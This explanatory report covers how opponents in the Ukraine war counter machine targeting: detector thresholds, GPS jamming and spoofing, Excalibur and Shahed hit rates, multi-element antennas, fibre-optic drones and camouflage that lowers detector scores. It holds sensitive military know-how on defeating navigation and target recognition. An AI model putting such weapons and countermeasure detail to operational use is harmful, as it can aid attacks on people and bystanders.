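# How battlefield opponents adapt to machine targeting, and what robustness tests miss

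## What machine targeting is and how an opponent can respond

Machine targeting is the use of software to search for, recognise, follow or select targets, with or without a person approving the strike. Parts of it are decades old. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, reports that in the 1980s the American Tomahawk cruise missile corrected its course by comparing camera images of the ground with pictures stored on board. The equipment has since become small and cheap. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile carries a unit of about 20 kg for this job, but a computer the size of a credit card can now do it, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, puts the price of one Chinese version at about $100. At that price, armies can afford to put the software on weapons they expect to lose, as both sides do in the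 war in Ukraine.

A countermeasure is any change an opponent makes to reduce a system's effect, such as adding a radio jammer or a coat of paint. An adaptive opponent observes how a system works, changes behaviour to defeat it, and does so again once the other side has found a fix. Whether a countermeasure succeeds depends on which part of the weapon it acts on, and weapons called "AI drones" can have very different parts. In some, a trained model (software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules) classifies the objects the camera shows. In others, the software only steers toward a target that a person has already picked.

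### One drone from launch to impact

The example here is a strike drone sent to attack a supply truck parked at the edge of a wood, several kilometres behind the front. The drone is a composite. Most fielded models lack some of the parts described below, and many have only the last two.

| Step | What enters | What comes out | Does a trained model do the work? | What an opponent can alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
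| Navigation | Satellite signals, or camera images and a stored map | A position and a course | Sometimes | Satellite and radio signals |
| Search | Footage, usually from a scout drone | A place worth a closer look | In part; people do most of it | Concealment, movement, the scout drone's survival |
| Detection | Single video frames | Boxes around possible objects | Yes | Outline, contrast, cover |
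| Target recognition | The pixels in each box | A label and a confidence score | Yes | Colour, shape, decoys |
| Operator's choice | Video over a radio link | A decision to strike this truck | No | The link, and the picture on the screen |
| Lock | The patch of image around the truck | The position of that patch in each new frame | Sometimes | Visibility, movement, surroundings |
| Terminal guidance | The patch's position | Steering commands | Not necessarily | Physical obstacles, the truck's own movement |

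Near the front, the pilot of a small first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by its video feed. A longer-range drone follows a prepared route, and an onboard computer works out its position by comparing camera images with stored satellite and terrain data. Ukrainian routes often have more than 1,000 waypoints, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. Some firms match the images with a neural network, a trained model with many layers of simple arithmetic, but older fixed methods like the Tomahawk missile's also work. Jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, and spoofing, which supplies a false signal that the receiver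 accepts as real, do not affect the image comparison under either method. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes the same kind of navigation on Russia's long-range Geran drones.

Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* explains that cheap strike drones usually have cameras too crude and flights too short to search for a target such as a truck, so a more expensive scout drone goes first. Software sorts some of the scouts' footage. In Vezha, the Ukrainian military's video-streaming system, it moves busy streams up the queue, but people still do most of the identifying and logging. An opponent can respond at this stage by hiding the truck or by shooting down the scout, and both armies in Ukraine work hard to shoot down scouts.

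The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules that cost about $50 to $100, showed CSIS how they work. The pilot picked out a moving truck and flipped one switch, a red square closed around the truck, and the software took over the flying. One algorithm followed the truck from frame to frame, a second handled the flight mechanics, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline. The module didn't need to identify the object as a truck because the pilot had already done that.

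A lock can therefore fail even when the system recognises the target correctly. Footage published in January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then diverting at the last moment into a pile of debris (Institute for the Study of War, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, 2025). The cause is not clear from the footage.

Terminal guidance, the automatic steering after the lock, covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. Jamming is a major reason for using it. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach roughly 200 to 300 metres, and a drone that locks from farther out no longer needs its radio link within that range. CSIS reports that the share of strikes reaching their target rose from around 10–20 percent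 to around 70–80 percent. But in May 2025, after almost two years of testing, one Ukrainian manufacturer told journalists that the technology was still "raw" on front-line drones and had trouble following moving targets. Both accounts could be true if they describe different drones, since the manufacturer also said that terminal guidance normally works on fixed-wing models that fly longer distances.

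The radio link can be jammed until the pilot has chosen a target. In the summer of 2024, the head of another Ukrainian drone company complained that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than near the targets, so pilots struggled to keep contact from launch onward. A drone lost to jamming before the pilot chooses a target never uses its trained model, so the loss is not evidence about the model's quality.

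### From pixels to a label

To recognise the truck without the pilot, the drone needs a trained model that turns an image into a decision. A camera frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is a few numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. The usual model is a convolutional neural network, which multiplies small patches of the grid by stored numbers called weights and adds up the results. One set of weights gives a high value over an edge and another over a corner. Later layers repeat the operation on those results and respond to combinations such as a wheel, a windscreen or the long box of a cargo bed. To train the model, people draw labelled boxes around trucks in many images, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the model's output is close to the labels.

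The model gives each candidate box a raw score *z* for each kind of object. A common formula, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), converts the raw score into a confidence score between 0 and 1. A raw score of 1.4 becomes 0.80, and a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.60. The output for our truck might be "truck, 0.80".

A score of 80 percent for "truck" can be read as an 80 percent chance that the object is a truck only if somebody has checked that the model's scores match how often it is right, on images like those the drone will meet. This matters when companies quote percentages. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, puts its model's certainty about Russian targets at over 80 percent, and shows a screen on which nearby vehicles score up to 90 percent and distant ones less. Those figures don't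 show how many vehicles the model misses. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the same outlet that, in battlefield tests of the models the force had tried, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, although the training data included plenty of Russian tanks.

The software discards every box that scores below a set threshold and passes the rest to the pilot's screen or, in a fully autonomous weapon, to the lock. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.70, the truck scores 0.80, and a farm tractor in the next field scores 0.62, so only the truck passes. The crew then hangs a net over the truck, and its score drops to 0.58. The drone's developers can detect the truck again by lowering the threshold to 0.55, but then the tractor passes too, and a strike on it would be a false engagement, an attack on something that is not a lawful target.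 Hiding a truck can therefore push the attacker toward settings that endanger bystanders.

Distance lowers the score as well. If the truck covers 80 by 30 pixels at 500 metres, it covers 40 by 15 at a kilometre, a quarter as many pixels. A Ukrainian drone programmer told Euromaidan Press that reliability drops quickly once a target is only a few pixels across. Reports of the usable range differ widely. CSIS gives an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions, compared with 300 metres earlier. The manufacturer who considered the technology raw said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Camera quality probably explains much of the gap, because many FPV drones still send low-resolution analogue video.

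### Snow, a net, and an opponent who keeps responding

The detector can miss our truck for different reasons, which call for different remedies. It may have snowed overnight, or the drone may arrive at dusk. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, first trained its models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When the Russians withdrew from the north and the fighting settled into front lines, those models became much less useful because the new footage came from drones, at different angles and resolutions. Russia's Yolka interceptor, which steers by machine vision, reportedly does worse when its crew launches it toward the sun. Snow, dusk and glare don't change in response to the detector, so a developer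 can collect more images, retrain, and expect the improvement to last.

The net over the truck is a countermeasure. Suppose the crew hangs it once, based on a general guess about what drones respond to, and then leaves it alone. Russian ground crews did something similar after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone raid on Russian air bases, when they repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them. New data can overcome this kind of change too. The Avengers team keeps a separate set of test images that includes tanks in other colours, tanks in bushes and tanks under anti-drone nets, and good results on it are some evidence that a model can cope with nets of that kind.

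When an opponent adapts, such a result no longer reliably predicts the next month's performance. The drone's developers retrain on netted trucks, and strikes on netted trucks succeed again. The crews notice and change the net, park elsewhere, or put a dummy truck beside the real one. The images that reach the detector now depend on how well it did before, and each fix gives the other side a reason to alter them. CSIS describes Ukrainian engineers frequently retraining their models on fresh combat data to keep up with decoys and camouflage, which suggests that they do not expect any one fix to last.

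It is often impossible to tell from a single missed truck whether the opponent or a natural change in conditions caused the miss. A camouflage net and a snowfall may lower the system's score by the same amount. The two causes can be told apart only over time, by checking whether the failures return after a repair, and few public accounts from the war follow one system long enough to do this.

### How much is in the field, and who chooses the target

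Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones in 2024. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, counted 10,000 that definitely had AI guidance, about half of one percent, but cautioned that the true number might be much higher. A person selected the target for these drones, and software flew the final approach. Bondar also estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted such guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, but she was inferring its intentions, as Kyiv had published no purchasing target. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had yet used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. Meanwhile, both sides had turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, a much simpler way to counter jamming.

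The institute relayed reports that there was already an exception, a Russian drone that classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. The drones were said to fly in groups of up to six, and Russian forces to launch 30 to 50 a day. CSIS later judged in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, and named a drone of this sort, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians had found no parts in the V2U for communicating with an operator.

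Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that by August 2026 machine vision was in use at scale only for locking onto a target after an operator had chosen it, though both armies were testing drones that choose targets themselves. A strike on 6 July that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia prompted the investigation. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators directed a Russian Molniya drone to a particular petrol station, and on the final stretch the onboard software selected its own target, reportedly after training on images of propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. This account rests on Ukrainian investigators, who pointed to the missing antennas and to unencrypted terrain images and code on an Nvidia Jetson Orin,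 a small civilian computer. Nvidia confirmed the hardware from photographs.

Such hardware has since turned up more widely. *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports the same computer in several kinds of Russian strike weapons with machine vision. A module in the wreckage shows that a weapon could run a detector, but not that the detector chose the target. Kryzhanivska reports that the drones that struck Kyiv on 2 December used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. None of these reports gives a 2026 total to compare with the 10,000 of 2024.

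Opinions differ on how soon these weapons will no longer need an operator. Developers who spoke to Euromaidan Press considered unsupervised search and attack still very hard to make reliable at scale. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that the necessary hardware and software already exist, and that large numbers of cheap weapons would make up for an error rate of even 25 percent. The disagreement is partly about what counts as reliable, since an army needs a far better detector if it wants to avoid hitting a tractor by mistake.

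Removing the pilot also changes which countermeasures work. An opponent can stop a remotely piloted weapon by jamming its control link before it locks onto a target, but a weapon without a pilot has no such link to jam. A dummy truck has to deceive the pilot if there is one, and otherwise only has to score above the software's threshold. Even pilots who make the final decision may rely on the label the software displays, especially when many labels arrive in a short time, so a countermeasure that changes the label can also change the pilot's decision.

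Jamming an autonomous drone can have unintended consequences. The Financial Times, as relayed in the Ukrainian news article *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, quotes presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov on the drones now reaching Kyiv. He says that when jammed, drones running their standard program keep searching for a target until they run out of fuel, while those running another program strike anywhere.

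## Jamming and spoofing of navigation and radio links

The best publicly documented countermeasures from Ukraine interfere with a weapon's radio receivers rather than its image software. For a few of these weapons, someone counted hits before and after the opponent responded, which is rare for weapons that carry a trained model.

### How a receiver finds its position

Navigation satellites, such as GPS satellites, broadcast their positions and the exact time. Their signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a receiver can calculate its distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time. With a perfect clock, the receiver could fix its position from three satellites. But receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of one microsecond makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and needs a fourth satellite to solve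 for it.

The same arithmetic works on a line with two transmitters. Suppose they are 600 km apart, with a receiver between them at a distance *x* from the left one. If the clock error adds *e* kilometres to both measurements, the receiver measures *p*₁ = *x* + *e* and *p*₂ = (600 − *x*) + *e*. Subtracting one from the other removes *e* and gives *x* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂ + 600)/2. With measurements of 200 and 400 km, the receiver is 200 km from the left transmitter.

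Spoofing changes the measurements. If false signals make both distances 3 km longer, the result is still 200 km, because the formula attributes the whole change to the clock. If *p*₁ grows by 3 km and *p*₂ shrinks by 3 km, the result moves to 203 km. A spoofer therefore has to imitate several satellites at once, with delays that all fit one false location. When that works, the measurements agree with each other and the receiver gives a wrong position with no sign of error. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which an opponent cannot easily imitate, but civilian signals are open to anyone.

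Jamming is simpler than spoofing. GPS satellites orbit at about 20,200 km, and their signals reach the ground weaker than the noise in the receiver's own electronics. The receiver can find them only because each satellite repeats a known code. Adding up many repetitions in step with that code strengthens the signal while the noise averages out. A jammer raises the noise until this stops working. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a jammer 20 km away, about a thousand times closer than the satellite, delivers about a million times more power to the receiver for every watt it transmits. Encrypting the satellite signal does not prevent this. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, described the method in Business Insider's *Russia's jamming of American weapons in Ukraine* (2024) as "blasting a GNSS receiver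 with noise", where GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation.

Most guided munitions carry motion sensors that keep estimating the weapon's position after jamming blocks the navigation signal. The estimate drifts, so the weapon tends to miss by more the longer it flies without the signal, though whether the miss matters depends on the target.

### The Excalibur shell

Excalibur is a 155 mm artillery shell that uses a GPS receiver and small fins to steer toward target coordinates the crew enters before firing. It has no camera and no trained model. Ukrainian crews fired it from American M777 howitzers at guns and armoured vehicles roughly 24 to 39 km away.

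Ukraine had already stopped using the shell when the shell's record became public in the spring of 2024. In *Too Critical to Fail*, written testimony to a US House subcommittee dated 13 March, Patt (2024) said that 70 percent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 percent did after six weeks, as Russia adapted its electronic warfare. Patt, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, argued that the Pentagon should update its software faster. A footnote credits the figure to Jack Watling of RUSI.

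In his spoken testimony the same day, Patt gave a different duration for the fall from 70 to 6 percent, saying it happened "over a matter of a few months" (House Armed Services Committee, *Too Critical to Fail*, 2024). His written and spoken testimony also differ on how long Ukrainian radios last before they need reprogramming, with about three months in one and about three weeks in the other. Such slips are common in testimony, but they are a good reason not to base a calculation on the six-week figure.

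In May 2024, The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments that put the success rate above 50 percent in early 2023 and below 10 percent some months later. The New York Times' *Some U.S. Weapons Stymied by Russian Jamming in Ukraine*, published the same month, drew on a Ukrainian research report that people familiar with the work had shown to the newspaper. It credits The Washington Post with first revealing the reports, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other. Online.ua's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian summary of the press coverage, gives the most detailed figures. The researchers had collected data on nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023 around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut.

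| Account | Success at first | Success later | Time taken | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, in writing | 70% | 6% | Six weeks | Watling of RUSI |
| Patt, aloud (House Armed Services Committee) | 70% | 6% | "A few months" | None given |
| The Washington Post | Over 50%, early 2023 | Under 10% | Several months | Ukrainian assessment from direct visual observation |
| Online.ua | 55% at its highest | 7% in July, 6% in August 2023 | January to August 2023 | Nearly 3,000 shells |

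All four accounts describe a fall to less than a tenth, but they differ on how fast it happened. The Ukrainian monthly figures are the better evidence because they come with dates and a sample. Patt's six weeks may describe the steepest part of the decline, or the experience of one sector, but Patt gives no breakdown that would confirm either. Watling and the newspapers give the same end point of 6 percent, which suggests they may have relied on the same Ukrainian data.

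Shorter retellings tend to leave out the Ukrainian researchers' own caution that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and observers didn't see many of them land. This could distort the trend, depending on what the researchers divided by. Suppose crews fire 100 shells, observers see 80 land, and 55 of those hit. Confirmed hits are 55 percent of the shells fired and 69 percent of those observed. If crews later fire another 100, observers see only 20 land, and 14 of those hit, confirmed hits fall to 14 percent of the shells fired, although the shell is as accurate as before. The choice of denominator might also explain the gap between 55 and 70 percent at the start.

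Missing observations probably don't explain the whole fall in the hit rate. One source recalled a stretch in which only one of 19 shells hit. Even in a run that short, so few hits would be very unlikely if the true rate were still above about a quarter, although the source presumably remembered an unusually bad stretch.

Jamming may not have been the only cause. According to The Washington Post, guided 155 mm shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and nobody quoted in the article could say why. Each Excalibur shot also needed time-consuming calculations and programming, so many crews had stopped using the shell before deliveries ended. The United States stopped sending Excalibur in late 2023, before anyone could show whether a repair would have restored the hit rate.

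### Other weapons under the same jamming

Excalibur was the worst affected of several weapons. The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, reached Ukraine in February 2023. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* recounts that a Ukrainian spokesperson praised its accuracy in March and that leaked American documents revealed worries about jamming a month later. According to the Washington Post's account of the Ukrainian assessments, success rates dropped within weeks of its introduction, and bombs missed by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. An improved version arrived in May, Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures in response over the summer, and the hit rate reached a low in July. It was still above 60 percent for much of the year, and the weapon stayed in use.

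Jamming could make rockets from the American HIMARS launcher miss by 15 metres or more. That was enough to put a rocket in the water beside a pontoon bridge but not enough to save a large ammunition depot, so a hit rate describes the effect of jamming poorly. One Ukrainian official called HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the second year, while Kyiv still considered the rockets effective.

Ukrainian aircraft began dropping the GBU-39, a small glide bomb, after November 2023, and nearly 90 percent of those dropped hit their targets. The assessments credited the bomb's small size, which makes it harder to detect and intercept, though that seems to explain how it survives air defences better than how it resists jamming. The ground-launched version did poorly, and a Pentagon official, apparently speaking of this weapon, named jamming as one of several reasons. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile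 was less susceptible to jamming because it has two ways to navigate besides GPS, one of which compares the terrain below with a stored map.

The fall from 55 to 6 percent is the most extreme result available, so it shouldn't be treated as typical of guided weapons. Ukrainian officials expected weapons that worked well in 2024 to become much less effective within a year, but that was a forecast.

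### Sending Shahed drones off course

Ukraine has used the same methods against the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran. Terzi and Khomovska of the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, describe a Ukrainian system called Pokrova that relies mainly on spoofing. The drone keeps flying but follows false coordinates and drifts off its route. Ukraine saves a scarce missile each time this works. The spoofing also affects civilian phones, and some people see their location jump during air-raid alerts.

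Some of the misdirected drones leave Ukraine. The monitoring group Hajun Project counted 38 that entered Belarus on 24 and 25 November 2024, a record at the time. Belarus scrambled jets in response.

Ukraine's daily tallies list a drone as "lost" when it neither reached its target nor was shot down. Euromaidan Press' *ISW*, a summary of an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, gives the figures for two raids in 2024 and attributes the losses to electronic warfare. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* also counts lost drones separately, for ten weeks in spring 2025. The two right-hand columns below are ratios of those figures.

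| Period | Launched | Shot down | Lost | Others | Lost, as a share of all launched | Lost, as a share of those not shot down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 78 | 23 | 4 | 22% | 85% |
| 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 52 | 50 | 8 | 45% | 86% |
| 1 March–12 May 2025 | 7,974 | 4,188 | 2,785 | 1,001 | 35% | 74% |

The rise in the lost share from 22 percent on one night in October to 45 percent on one in December may reflect a sharp improvement in Ukrainian electronic warfare, and the Institute for the Study of War did find that losses grew across October and November. But a drone that has been shot down can no longer drift into Belarus, and among the drones that air defences did not shoot down, the lost share was practically the same on both nights. The totals don't show whether the guns mostly act before the spoofing takes effect. If they do, the December figure could reflect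 gunners shooting down a smaller share of the drones, with no change in the spoofing. If the spoofing acts first, the improvement is real.

"Lost" can also include drones that crashed from a mechanical fault, and many of the drones in these raids are cheap decoys that may never have had a target. The Institute for Science and International Security does not estimate how many of its 2,785 lost drones were lost to jamming or spoofing, so that number is best read as an upper limit on electronic losses among the drones that nobody shot down.

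### Antennas that cancel interference

Russia responded by improving the drones' controlled reception pattern antennas (CRPAs), which went from eight elements to sixteen in 2024–2025, according to Terzi and Khomovska.

A controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA) uses several small antennas, called elements, in place of one. A signal reaches each element at a slightly different time, depending on the signal's direction. The electronics shift and scale each element's output before adding the outputs together, and these adjustments determine the directions from which signals are strengthened or suppressed.

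The main GPS signal has a wavelength of about 19 cm. If two antenna elements are half a wavelength apart, about 9.5 cm, and a jammer is on the horizon in line with both, its noise reaches the farther element half a cycle late, so the two copies cancel when added. The signal from a satellite directly overhead reaches both elements at the same moment, so its copies add up. If the jammer is in another direction, the electronics shift the phase of one element's signal until the noise cancels again.

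The antenna can suppress a jammer without information about its location. Satellite signals are weaker than the receiver's noise, so any strong signal must be interference. The electronics can keep adjusting the antenna's elements to minimize the total received power. They hold one element fixed, because otherwise they could minimize the power by switching every element off. The same procedure suppresses a spoofer on the ground if its false signals are strong enough to stand out.

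An antenna with *n* elements can cancel interference from at most *n* − 1 separate directions, so going from eight elements to sixteen raises the maximum from seven to fifteen. Real antennas do somewhat worse, and when a satellite lies close to a jammer's direction, the antenna cancels the satellite's signal too. Adding elements therefore means the defender needs jammers in more directions, but it does not make jamming impossible.

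The effect of jamming and spoofing should appear in the number of drones that get through. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) gives monthly figures for 2025, and *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII* (Welsch) gives them for April and May 2026. The two use different methods but agree closely where they overlap. For October 2025, Anokhin counts 989 hits and Welsch counts 979.

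| Month | Drones launched | Hits | Hits per 100 launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2,629 | 90 | 3.4 |
| February | 3,904 | 102 | 2.6 |
| March | 4,198 | 377 | 9.0 |
| April | 2,422 | 379 | 15.6 |
| May | 4,003 | 714 | 17.8 |
| June | 5,438 | 760 | 14.0 |
| July | 6,297 | 723 | 11.5 |
| August | 4,128 | 680 | 16.5 |
| September | 5,643 | 737 | 13.1 |
| October | 5,298 | 989 | 18.7 |
| November | 5,447 | 826 | 15.2 |
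| December | 5,131 | 886 | 17.3 |
| April 2026 | about 6,600 | 595 | about 9 |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 458 | 6.1 |

The hit rate rose about sixfold between February and April 2025. Anokhin attributes this partly to the sixteen-element antennas, and also to targets closer to the front and to cameras and modems that let operators correct a drone's course in flight. The monthly totals do not show how much each contributed. Russia launches decoys in the same raids, so a change in their proportion could also have changed the rate, because Anokhin's estimates for the early months use a constant share of 59 percent strike drones.

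These figures also don't give monthly totals for drones lost to electronic warfare. Anokhin's table counts every drone that did not hit its target as an interception, whether a missile destroyed it or a false signal led it into a field.

By May 2026 the hit rate had fallen by two-thirds from its October peak, although Russia was still obtaining the antennas from China. Welsch credits better coordination and new interceptor drones, which ram or blow up a Shahed in the air and do not depend on confusing its navigation. Ukraine seems to have reduced the hit rate largely by switching to another kind of defence, but electronic warfare may also have contributed. In October 2025 about one in eleven of the drones that Ukraine failed to intercept missed, and in May 2026 more than one in four did. Welsch connects the misses with the growing size of the raids, but spoofing would also raise the share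 that miss.

### From radio links to cable

A pilot's control link can be attacked in the same way as satellite navigation. In *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, Watling and Sylvia (2025) describe armies that have come to depend on the radio spectrum because every soldier carries electronic equipment. A small FPV drone depends on it completely, for both the pilot's commands and the video.

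A jammer near the drone has an advantage over a distant pilot. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and the jammer is 200 metres from it, the jammer is 50 times closer, and its signal at the drone is 2,500 times stronger per watt transmitted. As the drone descends to attack, hills and trees also begin to block the pilot's signal. The link is therefore weakest in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot most needs it. A repeater, usually another drone that relays the signal from higher up or closer in, makes up for some of this loss. In autumn 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported Serhii Beskrestnov's observation that Russian use of repeaters had grown steadily for six months.

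A fibre-optic cable can replace a drone's radio link. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it as it flies, and commands and video travel through the fibre as light. A radio jammer cannot affect these signals, and the picture is sharper than most radio video.

Fibre-optic cable adds weight to a drone. In September 2025 Russian sources published footage of cheap Molniya-2 drones flying on cable and claimed ranges of 20 km in one case and 40 km in another. Beskrestnov pointed out that the cable leaves less capacity for the warhead and shortens the flight. The cable can also snag. One Russian design puts the fibre on a repeater drone as well, reportedly extending the reach to 50 or 60 km, and adjusts the cable's tension to keep it off the ground.

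Jammers on Ukrainian heavy bomber drones have given Russia another reason to control drones by fibre-optic cable. The jammers disrupt the radio-controlled drones sent to intercept the bombers, so Russian units have begun to hunt them with fibre-optic interceptors. One Russian blogger complained that there were too few of these interceptors.

Fibre-optic cable had not replaced radio control by the autumn of 2025. A Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv reported that the Russian FPV drones it faced were still mostly radio-controlled, because there were too few trained fibre-optic pilots. An army that stopped jamming because fibre-optic drones are immune to it would lose its protection against radio-controlled ones.

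Some Russian changes have instead added a link to a weapon that had none. The original Shahed flew to fixed coordinates without an operator. Newer versions carry a camera and a radio modem so that an operator can chase a moving target, and footage from 1 October 2025 reportedly shows one striking a moving locomotive in the Chernihiv region. But a link to an operator can be cut, even without a jammer. When Starlink satellite terminals turned up on Russian strike drones in early 2026, Ukraine asked for help from SpaceX, the network's owner, which according to Terzi and Khomovska had begun restricting the terminals by 1 February and moved toward allowing only verified ones to work.

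### From radio links to cameras

The other way to counter jamming is terminal guidance, which steers the drone by camera once the pilot has locked onto a target from outside the jammer's range. Most terminal guidance needs no machine learning.

The simplest tracker stores the patch of image around the target. It lays the patch over the next video frame at many positions, multiplies the overlapping pixel values, and adds up the products after correcting for brightness. The position with the highest total becomes the target's new location. The tracker isn't trained on examples, and it would follow a truck, a cow or a heap of sand equally well. When smoke covers a truck, the best match may be a piece of road, and if the software then updates its stored patch, it will go on following the road.

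Some products, like The Fourth Law's module, add a trained model, but even their gain under jamming comes mainly from not needing a radio link. The rise in successful strikes that CSIS reported for terminal guidance is therefore weak evidence of how well the software recognises targets.

Fibre-optic drones would make a useful comparison because they also escape radio jamming, but a human pilot steers them all the way. If camera-guided and fibre-optic drones attacked similar targets in the same sector, the difference in their hit rates would show roughly how much better or worse the software performs than a pilot with a clear picture. A comparison with ordinary radio drones mixes that difference with the effect of the jammer. To isolate the effect of machine learning, a tester would have to fly a trained tracker and a simple one under the same jamming.

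### What carries over to machine learning

The months of decline in the Excalibur figures in 2023 measure how long Russian forces took to notice the shells and to place and adjust their jammers. Russia already had jammers and knew that GPS was vulnerable to them, so a half-life calculated from these figures does not estimate how fast a target-recognition model would lose accuracy. An opponent who wants to defeat a detector has to find out which changes in appearance lower its score, usually without access to the model, and learns the result only from which vehicles survive. This could take longer than adapting to Excalibur did, but it could also be faster, because a truck crew can try a new camouflage net the same day, while a powerful jammer has to come from a factory.

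Camouflage would probably also do less even damage than jamming, because a net protects one truck, from some angles, against some detection models, while noise affects every receiver of the same type within the jammer's reach. Average performance might therefore fall more gently than Excalibur's did, with certain vehicles or places becoming almost impossible to detect while others stay easy.

The fixes for jamming and camouflage differ even more. A controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA) cancels strong noise from a given direction whatever the noise contains, and engineers can calculate in advance how many directions it can handle. There is no equivalent calculation for how different the next camouflage net must be before a retrained detector fails again.

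Spoofing resembles the deception of a target detector more closely than jamming does. A jammed receiver usually detects that it has lost the signal, and the weapon can switch to its motion sensors, but a spoofed receiver produces a precise, false position, much as a detector can give a decoy a confidence score of 0.90. Storm Shadow's protection is a second source of information that does not fail in the same way, and this approach could help against both spoofing and decoys. For example, a thermal camera can check what an ordinary camera detects, as long as the opponent has not altered the target's heat as well as its paint.

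Excalibur's 55 percent score was accurate against an army that had not yet responded to the shell, but by August 2023 it no longer helped a battery commander decide whether to fire one. A newly fielded detector's accuracy score has the same defect, because it also dates from before the opposing crews had a reason to change anything.

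## Changing what a target looks like

In early 2026, Ukraine began sending drones with target-recognition software along supply roads far behind the front, which gave Russian truck crews a reason to change how their vehicles looked. By the end of May, some army trucks carried bold white stripes. A person watching the drone's video would still see a truck, but a trained model might not detect it.

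### Why a person still sees a truck

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, described to the broadcaster RFE/RL how a detector comes to depend on paint. During training, the algorithm learns which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. It doesn't learn that a crew can change a vehicle's paint in an afternoon. If nearly every Russian army truck in the training images is dark green, green becomes as good a sign of a truck as wheels are.

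The invented truck from the first section had a raw score of 1.4 and a confidence score of 0.80. Suppose the raw score adds the contributions of four features to a fixed offset. A real network has far more terms, but its last step is usually a similar sum.

| Contribution to the raw score | Green truck | Striped truck |
|---|---|---|
| Body colour and texture | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Wheels | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Windscreen | 0.7 | 0.7 |
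| Outline of the cargo box | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fixed offset | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Raw score | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Confidence score | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The stripes leave the whole truck visible but weaken three features at once, which brings the total score below the threshold of 0.70. A net or a load of branches has the same effect, mainly by disrupting the outline.

A person can fall back on other knowledge. The object is on a road, has a cab at the front, and moves at the speed of traffic. Most people have also seen buses covered in advertising and know that paint doesn't turn a vehicle into something else.

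How much painted stripes lower the model's score depends on its training images, which the crew painting the truck has never seen. A model trained on trucks of many colours would rely little on body colour, and the same stripes might barely lower its score.

### The Hornet

According to a Russian military blogger, the stripes are supposed to confuse the Hornet, a battery-powered, fixed-wing drone that weighs about 15 kg and has a 2.2-metre wingspan. An American company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, makes the drone, which reportedly costs $6,000. The company publishes no specifications. Shumlianskyi (2026) based the description in *American Hornet* on press reports and Russian examinations of wreckage, to avoid telling Russian forces anything new. Some details may therefore apply only to the versions that crashed.

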